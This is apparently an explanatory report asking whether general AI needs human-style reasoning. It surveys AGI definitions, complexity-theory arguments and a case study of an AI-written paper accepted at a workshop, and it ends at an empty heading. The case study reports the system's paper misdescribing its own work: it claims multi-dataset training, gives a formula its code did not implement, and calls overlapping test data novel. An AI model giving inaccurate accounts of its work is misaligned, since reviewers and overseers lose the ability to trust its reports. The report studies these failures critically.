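# Does general AI need human-style reasoning? The evidence from AI-produced science

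## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. People who do this work well reason by forming an idea of what might be true, testing it, and changing their minds if the test goes against them. In 2025, a paper written by an AI system passed peer review at a workshop of a machine-learning conference. Did writing it take human-style reasoning, and if not, does AGI need such reasoning? *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) argues that current systems carry out the steps of research without the habits of thought that make science self-correcting. Whether a fully general system could also work without those habits depends partly on the facts and partly on what people mean by "AGI", "reasoning" and "need".

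### An unknown salt

A laboratory exercise helps to distinguish the meanings. Students have to name the metal in a clear solution. One writes "silver" because examiners often use silver nitrate. Another measures the solution's spectrum and copies down the name of the nearest match in a library of known spectra. A third adds dilute hydrochloric acid and sees a white solid form, which points to silver, lead or mercury, the common metals whose chlorides can stay undissolved. The solid doesn't dissolve in hot water, as lead chloride would. It dissolves in ammonia, which would blacken the mercury compound but dissolve silver chloride, so the third student also writes "silver".

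A marker who sees only the answer sheets gives all three the same grade. The difference appears later, when the examiner hands out a mixture, or a salt that is missing from the spectral library. Ríos-García and colleagues built a simulated version of this exercise for AI systems, with a limited volume of sample, so a badly chosen test wastes sample that the system may need later.

### AGI by results and AGI by process

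Most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, not how it does it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter (systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work"), and drew six principles from them. The first is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, which means, as they note, that an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way. They argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. Their "Competent AGI" level requires performance at or above that of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

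The same idea has a mathematical form. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in a system's Legg-Hutter score, a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable tasks μ

Here π is the system, V(π, μ) is its expected reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task. Simple tasks, which have a lower K(μ), count more than complicated ones. The sum doesn't depend on how π chooses its actions, so a system that guessed right on every task would get the highest possible score.

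Definitions based on results have their own weakness, because somebody has to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that these definitions usually don't specify the tests, the rule for combining scores or the pass mark, and that the party claiming success often supplies all three. The Legg-Hutter score covers every computable task, but it weights them by program length, which depends on the notional computer that runs the program. According to the survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of that computer can make any software agent appear optimal.

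Other writers judge intelligence by how a system reaches its answers. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish "human-level" intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from "human-like" intelligence, which is thinking by comparable means, and note that neither implies the other. They seek the human-like kind and define it by an architecture whose requirements include combining input from different senses in one shared representation and revising knowledge without retraining. Their best argument against relying on scores is that a score reflects both ability and prior exposure to the material. A student who answers a chemistry question correctly may understand chemistry or may have seen last year's paper, and an examiner can't tell which from the mark. John Searle made an older argument for the same side with his Chinese Room, in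 which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that competent output does not amount to understanding.

If AGI means a system whose cognition works like ours, then "AGI requires human-like processes" is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Even a machine that cured every disease would not be an AGI if it worked differently. Subasioglu and Subasioglu openly call their definition a stipulation. Stipulating a definition is legitimate, but it doesn't show what machines that work differently will be able to do.

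Some definitions fall in between. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and awards ten points out of a hundred for "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve new problems without relying only on learned routines. A system with none of this ability could score at most 90, so AGI in this sense requires reasoning. (GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 7 of the 10 points and 57 overall.) But the test gives points for correct answers, however the system produces them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists reasoning among ten faculties without specifying how a system must do it. The survey of AGI definitions describes another middle position, in which intelligence is adaptation with limited resources. This rules out a student who carries a library of every possible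 spectrum, because the library takes too many resources, but it doesn't require human-style thinking.

The question is worth investigating only if AGI is defined by results, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense. People also disagree about how good those results must be. Johnson reports the case made by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, who think current language models are already good enough.

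### Transformative capability

Much of the concern about AGI is about its consequences, which might arrive without it. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI system has transformative capability if it can bring about a change of that size in the economy or in the pace of science, whether or not the system is general.

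An AI system could be transformative by being very good at a few important things. Open Philanthropy gives the example of AI that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. A machine that could identify any compound and design any material might transform industry and still be very bad at running a school. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets the threshold at replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, and allows a collection of narrow systems to meet it together. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for a narrow technology with extreme effects, since they permanently changed war and diplomacy but had few other uses. It ranks the effects of the industrial revolution well above those of nuclear weapons, and also above those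 of electricity.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal), as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical average. The definitions allow narrow AI to be transformative, but the economist Ben Jones's work on bottlenecks gives a reason to doubt that it would be. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises his argument. If AI makes one stage of research nearly free, the slow stages, such as physical experiments and regulatory approval, still set the pace, so covering many tasks matters more than superhuman skill at a few.

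A system can also be AGI without transforming anything. Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI once it can do the tasks, even if law or cost keeps it out of use.

### How the systems work

The systems in dispute are built around a large language model (LLM), which is a type of neural network. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model generates text by producing one fragment, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

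Each fragment a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do better by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that "reasoning" systems, which developers train to work this way, have become mainstream since January 2025. It also shows a model doing better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions as it gets more computation at answer time.

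An agent is an LLM running in a loop. Given the unknown salt, the model writes an instruction to add hydrochloric acid. Software passes the instruction to the laboratory, or a simulation of one, and puts the result, "white precipitate", into the model's input. The model then decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, prompts the model, routes its requests to tools, keeps the history, and stops the loop when some condition is met. An "AI scientist" is an agent system meant to carry research from idea to written paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes AI scientists, which work through the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision with some autonomy, from scientific assistants, which may search, code and write under close human direction.

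Some tasks also have a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer. Examples are a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof, a suite of tests for software, and a measured score. The salt exercise has a verifier, since the examiner knows what went into the vial. Most open-ended research does not, because the researcher also has to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer.

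Verifiers and scaffolds make it hard to say where any reasoning happens. A model might only guess metals, while a program around it tests each guess and discards the failures. The model never revises anything, but the system as a whole works by conjecture and refutation. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The claim that an AI produced a result without reasoning can therefore be true of the model even when it is false of the system.

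### What "reasoning" means

People on different sides of this debate use the one word for at least three things.

The least demanding sense of "reasoning" is serial computation, in which each step depends on the result of the step before. The third student's tests were serial because there was no point in trying ammonia until the acid had produced a solid. But serial computation need not resemble human thought. Searching a sorted library of spectra by repeatedly halving it is also serial, and it doesn't involve forming a hypothesis.

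Another kind is written reasoning, the text a model produces. A model can write that it suspects silver and will add acid to check, then run the test, see no solid, and still answer "silver". It can also reach the right answer by an internal route that the text does not describe. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. If Mitchell is right, fluent written reasoning is weak evidence of either of the other kinds, because a model could reason well without showing it in the text, or write convincing text with no reasoning behind it.

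The most demanding sense of "human-style reasoning" is the scientist's discipline of forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. To make this countable, Ríos-García and colleagues labelled each step in an agent's record as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion, and then drew the links between steps. The resulting diagram has loops from hypothesis to test to changed belief and back if the agent follows this discipline, but is a straight line if it calls one tool after another without returning to earlier steps.

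Human-style reasoning means explicit, stepwise thought that forms hypotheses, tests them, revises beliefs on evidence, and carries over to unfamiliar problems. DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed from 1965, shows why the last condition matters. It inferred the structure of molecules by generating candidates, comparing them with the evidence and eliminating the ones that failed, with every inference open to inspection. But it could not solve other kinds of problems, so disciplined reasoning is not enough for generality. People don't always reason this way either. The term describes how scientists are supposed to think, and plenty of good science has come from stubbornness and luck.

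The meaning we give "reasoning" also determines what we can conclude from an AI system's success. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that sustained success would show that reasoning is possible without the explicit models of the world that many thought it needed. Someone else could agree about everything the machine did but conclude that discovery does not need reasoning.

### What "requires" means

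"AGI requires human-style reasoning" is true by definition if AGI means human-like cognition. Otherwise, it may mean that no machine of any design could be general without such reasoning, or only that the systems people are likely to build, with the data, computing power and training methods they will have, will not become general without it.

The salt exercise shows how much the last two can differ. With 20 metals that may each be present or absent, there are 2^20 possible mixtures, about a million, which a library could hold. With 40 metals there are about a trillion. A student who can test for one metal at a time needs only 20 tests in the first case and 40 in the second. A complete library is still possible in principle, so not every conceivable solver needs planned testing. In practice, the library soon becomes too large to build. Even then, the chemist's method may not be the only practical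 alternative, because a trained network might pick up regularities that let it identify mixtures absent from its training data, without forming a hypothesis. The hard part of the question is whether something like this holds across the whole range of intellectual work.

Only theory can establish a requirement for every possible system, and it can prove requirements about serial computation far more readily than about scientific discipline. A single clear counterexample would refute such a requirement. Claims about practice need observation. Peer review and expert grading help settle whether AI systems produce good science, but they judge the output and cannot show how the system arrived at it. Experiments that record an agent's steps examine the process directly, but only for the models available at the time. Experiments that alter a model's written reasoning can test whether its answers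 depend on that text. Verified discoveries, such as computer-checked proofs, remove doubt about whether the result is right and show how far search with a verifier can replace judgment, though only in fields that have a verifier. Forecasts and productivity figures bear on transformative capability, which could affect an economy well before anyone agreed that a system was general.

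## Theory: the case for and against other routes to general intelligence

The case that AGI could do without human-style reasoning often comes up in reply to a critic who has found something that language models do badly. It goes like this:

1. How intelligent a system is depends on what it can achieve, whatever goes on inside it.
2. AI systems have achieved some things that people thought would take human-style reasoning, and have done so without it.
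3. So the lack of human-style reasoning does not rule out AGI.

People can dispute any example, such as the AI-written paper that passed peer review, by denying that it was much of an achievement or that the system managed without reasoning. Even perfect examples would support only a modest conclusion. A machine that beats the world chess champion shows that chess doesn't need human thought, but AGI has to do everything else as well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. The argument does shift the burden of proof to those who think AGI needs human-style reasoning, who now have to name some intellectual work that a machine couldn't do without it.

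The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down on unfamiliar problems outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he cites as support a 2025 study by Apple researchers, in which language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when there were enough discs. He concedes that many people also fail with eight discs. But he thinks that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of computers, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should do better.

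One reply is that a model can write a short program that solves the puzzle, as a sensible person would for a large tower. Marcus answers that the models' code isn't reliable either. People also rely on learned shortcuts all the time, as when a fielder catches a ball without solving the equations of its flight. Anything with limited time and memory has to use shortcuts, so we should ask how well they work on new problems.

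This dispute is less about human-style reasoning than it seems. Marcus says LLMs do worse at the Tower of Hanoi than a conventional algorithm, which doesn't think like a person at all. He would like machines to have the causal reasoning of our best scientists, but his complaint about the puzzle is that the models get it wrong, and that can change from one model to the next.

### Judging by results

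Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing foresaw the objection that a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well.

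Turing worried that his imitation game, now called the Turing test, was unfair to machines, because one that thinks well but strangely might be recognized as a machine and fail. So the test allows for other kinds of thinking, but a machine must still produce human-looking output to pass.

Legg and Hutter dropped the human judge. In their framework, the environment sends an agent an observation and a reward in each round, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time, but a good agent notices if the coins are biased and changes its guess. Formally, an agent is any rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. Legg and Hutter explicitly leave open how the agent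 arrives at those probabilities, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing keys.

The Legg-Hutter score, Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), adds up the rewards V that an agent π can expect across all computable environments μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can dominate the sum. V is an expected value, so luck doesn't raise it. In their example, a questioner repeatedly puts down a $10 note and asks a player "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note in every round except the 13th, when, unknown to the player, it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" in that round and live, but Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer.

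The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that specifies the environment, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to justify giving simple environments more weight. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is also hard to turn into a test because it is only "asymptotically computable", as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. More computation brings an estimate closer to the true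 score without ever reaching it.

### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. For a test lasting an hour, the programmers would list every sensible conversation that fits into that time. At each turn, the machine would find a conversation on the list that begins exactly like the one it is having, and type the next line. Block thought that such a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

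Nobody could build a lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would need about 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, thinks this objection misses the point, because the table shows that good output doesn't amount to intelligence, and how big an unintelligent machine has to be is a separate question. He adds that LLMs have now shown that such a machine can be much smaller than the universe.

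But that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute. An LLM can't be Block's machine. It has far too little memory to store every conversation, and it responds sensibly to sentences nobody has written before, so it must work out its replies from patterns, which we may or may not want to call intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't exclude the table either. The weights add up to a finite total, so environments beyond some level of complexity contribute almost nothing to the score. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so rewards after some number of rounds also contribute almost nothing. That leaves a finite number of possible histories, and a table that listed a good enough action for each could score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It would even seem to learn, because it would have different entries for a run of heads and a run of tails. The formula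 has no term for the machine's size or speed.

Block's example therefore shows that process matters to what most of us mean by "intelligent", but not that it matters to what a machine can achieve. If AGI means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work, an impossibly large table would be an AGI, and its owner could use it to cure diseases. The only obstacle is size, as it was for the library of spectra, so a machine that people can build has to exploit regularities instead of storing every answer.

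Maudlin has another argument, which is harder to answer because it applies even if AGI is purely a matter of results. When we conclude that someone is intelligent, we look for the best explanation of their behaviour, and we should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. A person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things, because those abilities tend to occur together in people. If a machine trained on thousands of law exams passes, we learn less about what else it can do. Knowing the process therefore helps us predict results that nobody has tested yet.

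### What written steps add

Theory can also help identify which processes could work. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, typically dozens, to produce each new fragment. Each layer handles all the positions in the text at once, so a single pass has the same number of sequential stages whether the problem is short or long.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Tracking the positions of five cups through a long list of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on) is outside that class if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as is widely believed but not proven. In that case, a transformer that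 had to answer at once would fail on long enough lists, however well it was trained.

A transformer can track the order of swapped cups if it writes the order down after each swap, because each line is easy to work out from the one before. In a 2023 paper, "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought", Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup problem and every other problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for "feasible".

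*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations, and cites this theorem as proof that transformers are capable of it. It adds that training a model to predict text need not produce the ability. The theorem shows that suitable settings of the network exist, but not whether training will find them.

A parallel machine could track the cups by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would get it through a thousand swaps in ten rounds. The number of rounds has to grow with the list, but slowly. For other problems, such as finding the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, theorists believe that no such drastic shortcut exists. A big enough lookup table would avoid the steps altogether, but there are ten ways to swap two of five cups, so a table for lists of n swaps would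 need 10^n entries. If the conjectures are right, some problems therefore require serial computation on any machine of feasible size.

These theorems rule out a general system that answers every question in a single pass, but they leave almost every other design open and don't require human-style reasoning. Tracking cups involves no hypothesis, test or change of mind. The steps needn't be in English or any other form a person could read, and a network that ran its layers repeatedly could take them without writing anything. An agent can also hand the whole list of moves to a program.

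### Is human-level behaviour too hard to learn?

A much more sweeping result would settle the matter against all current approaches. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say that they have proved that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable: possible in principle, but infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. She needs a program, no longer than some limit, that meets this condition:

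Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things that people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random from B would look human. The program has to beat that chance by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situations take longer to describe, though not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. These requirements are very weak, so if she can't meet them, nobody working with messier data should expect to build a human-like mind.

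The proof starts from a problem theorists already know to be hard. Someone has a source of examples with yes-or-no labels, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of deciding whether three colours are enough for a map.) Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The argument concludes that Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast way to learn, because if she did, she could run it on the examples and solve the hard problem by checking whether the resulting program beat chance.

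Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the informal argument, which is about data on human behaviour, and the proof, which requires a learner that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate. Human behaviour is highly structured; for example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules. A method could learn from such data and still fail on data constructed to be unlearnable.

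Guerzhoy shows that the same proof gives false results when applied to other tasks. It would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions of cryptography, which are practically impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such things. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, for the same reason that written steps help a transformer with the cups. Leaving it out makes the learning problem artificial. A repaired proof would also have to account for how some network designs suit some kinds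 of data, as convolutional networks suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so the question is open again.

Dr. Ingenia's test looks only at behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that many algorithms might behave like people while working differently inside. A valid version of the theorem would therefore rule out learning to imitate people, whether or not the machine reasoned like them. But it wouldn't apply to a machine that had no need to imitate people. A program that finds proofs no person would think of could fail the test because it did better than people. The proof never uses the fact that the behaviour is human, so one could replace "what people might do" with "the correct answer" and run it again. Guerzhoy's objection would then still apply, because the correct answers to real scientific questions aren't arbitrary either.

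### The claim that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the four San Diego scholars, argued in a *Nature* essay in February 2026 that current models are already AGI. If that were true, there would be no need to argue about what is possible. As Johnson reports, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, or a human-like design, since the brain is only one way to build a mind.

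The four scholars sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is passing the Turing test. In March 2025, other researchers at their university found that judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified actual people as human. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. The scholars think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we accept other people as intelligent on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads.

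Some critics object to how the essay uses its terms. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the essay for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Daniel Story, in another comment on Daily Nous, points out that the essay defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, but then calls it anthropocentric to count tasks that involve moving a body. This weakens the essay's claim that AI meets its definition, though it matters less if AGI is understood as the ability to do intellectual work.

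Autonomy is a more serious problem. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The essay concedes that current models act only when someone prompts them, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when asked. Conner considers this argument much too hasty. The comparison works for answering questions, but a large part of intellectual work, including a scientist's, is deciding which questions to ask.

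A scaffold can prompt a model to choose what to investigate next and then to investigate it. That would give the system as a whole some autonomy without changing the model. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that models still depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. Experiments can test this claim, and it may hold for only some systems.

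Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to treat LLM text as a sign of thought, because engineers build LLMs to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. This is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, which rewards text of that kind. The argument is much weaker where success doesn't depend on impressing a reader. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

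Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry about benchmarks, because developers can train models on material that closely resembles the tests. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. They say that very different processes can produce the same output. They also cite a study in which LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

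That example supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. The difference in process showed up as a difference in behaviour once the researchers looked at the uncertain cases. A good enough set of tests would include such cases, so the overconfidence would count against the models under a definition based on results, without anyone having to look inside them. Their argument about mathematics is partly about process too. They dismissed the proofs that AI had found by early 2026 as recombinations of existing techniques, applied to isolated and sometimes obscure problems. Obscurity does make a result less impressive, but a proof that recombines known techniques is still a proof and has to count under a definition based on results.

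### Whether all routes lead to the same place

One objection is that there may be only one route to general intelligence. A machine too small to hold a table of every situation has to find abstractions that cover many situations. A new problem has too many possible solutions to try them all, so the machine has to search selectively. To act well, it has to predict what its actions will do, which takes a model of the world. According to this objection, abstraction, selective search and a world model together amount to reasoning, whatever the machine is made of. *Theory is all you need* (2024) makes a related claim about people. It traces new knowledge to our ability to form theories, think about what would happen if things were different, and intervene in the world to find out, and it doubts that machines can easily replicate this. If new knowledge can't come about in any other way, a machine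 that produced it would have to acquire the same ability.

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved part of this argument. They showed that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, many steps ahead, in an environment it can fully observe, then anyone who can watch its choices can recover an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The observer offers the agent goals that work like bets on how often an action will have a certain effect, and infers the probabilities from the bets it prefers. The better the agent performs and the longer its plans, the more accurate the model must be.

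But because the method uses only the agent's choices, the theorem would also hold for an enormous lookup table. The table's entries would contain the information about the world, but nothing in it would ever form a theory. The proof shows that a general agent must have specific knowledge, but not how the agent gets or uses that knowledge.

Search in chess is a similar case. Kasparov and Deep Blue both looked ahead, and both had ways of judging a position without playing it out. But Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a few good ones. If that counts as convergence, then machines can converge with us and still think very differently. They can also have a different balance of abilities. Under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that uses its strengths to make up for severe weaknesses creates a "brittle illusion" of generality,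 so the test of long-term memory doesn't allow external tools. *A bad definition of AGI* objects that some real AGIs would fail such a test. If only results count, a machine can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping excellent notes.

The objection is partly right about evidence. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, a player that keeps guessing "one" after a long run of double heads will probably miss out on winnings, whether or not it could have put a hypothesis about the coins into words. Across many unfamiliar environments, an agent that doesn't adjust to what it observes will score poorly. So a general system has to respond to evidence and cope with new problems, which are two of the things human-style reasoning is for. But none of these arguments shows that it has to do so by explicit, stepwise thought.

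## Peer review: the AI-written papers that were accepted

Theory hasn't settled whether AGI needs human-style reasoning, so this section looks at what machines have produced. In 2025, a paper written by the AI Scientist passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The team published its main account of the work, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), in *Nature* in March 2026.

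### How The AI Scientist works

A person gives the system a broad topic, and an LLM proposes research ideas. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan, and goes into an archive. The prompt for the next idea includes the earlier ones, with an instruction to propose something different. The LLM also searches a database of academic papers, and the system discards any idea too close to existing work.

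This check can fail. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the *Nature* paper, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that the system can reinvent an old idea without detecting it. They also mention that a human team later took up one of the system's ideas, carried it out better and published it in a physics journal.

The system runs its experiments in four stages. It gets a minimal program working, tunes settings such as the learning rate, carries out the main experiments, and then changes or removes parts one at a time to find out which matter.

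Each stage is a search through a tree of attempts. The model writes a plan and a program, and the software runs the program. If it crashes, the software labels the attempt "buggy" and keeps the error message. If it works, the software plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. Even a missing legend can get the attempt labeled "buggy". The software then picks several attempts and has the model write a new version of each, either to fix the bug or to improve the result. At the end of the stage, an LLM chooses the best attempt, and the next stage starts from there.

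Each run in the workshop test had 57 attempts, with at most an hour for each experiment and about 15 hours for the whole paper, according to the technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the code.

Another LLM writes the paper from the logged results, adds citations, and revises the draft after comments on its figures. Finally, the Automated Reviewer, an LLM instructed to review papers, scores the paper.

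People built this cycle of conjecture and test into the scaffold, and the search favours programs that run. This can select the wrong program, as it did for a paper on detecting crop pests. The system planned to train one network on several datasets, but the program it wrote to do this failed. It then used a program that trained a separate network on each dataset and ran without errors. The paper still described this as "multi-dataset training".

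### What the accepted paper got wrong

The accepted paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", is about a known weakness of neural networks. A child who can work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can usually work out 3 × 4 as well, but networks often struggle with new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist's idea was to add a penalty during training:

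L_total = L_main + λ · (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖², summed from t = 1 to T − 1

L_main measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The network reads an expression of T symbols one at a time, and h_t is its hidden state after symbol t, a list of numbers that carries information about what it has read so far. The penalty grows with the change in the hidden state from one symbol to the next, and λ sets its weight. The hypothesis was that a network whose state changed gradually would learn to build answers out of parts.

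The system trained a small network on 1,000 arithmetic expressions and tested it on 200 more. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% right. The penalty made successive states more alike by the paper's measure, but accuracy didn't improve and sometimes fell. The paper concluded that the penalty may conflict with the main aim of getting the answers right.

The team then read the code and found that it applied the penalty to the embeddings, not to the hidden states in the formula. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol on its own, before the network combines it with the others. Pulling them together doesn't make the network's memory change gradually and, if anything, makes "3" and "+" harder to tell apart.

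The test was also faulty. The paper described the 200 test expressions as new, but the program never checked them against the training set, and Yamada and colleagues estimated that about 57% appeared in both. The real figure was probably much higher. Each expression combined two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator. With addition and multiplication, the operators in the team's check, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions, and 1,000 random draws would include nearly all of them. Counting repeated test expressions only once would give an estimate of about 57%. Even with all four operators, the overlap would be around 95%. The test was meant to show whether the network could handle new combinations, but it contained hardly any.

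The paper also had smaller errors. It reported that adding an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of a network's input, made little difference, but its chart showed accuracy rising to 100%. It also credited the network's design to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

Neither of the two reviews that the team had permission to publish mentions the overlap. The reviewer who gave the highest score liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, but the program never squeezed it. The reviewer could hardly have known, since the paper gave the wrong formula.

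### The workshop test

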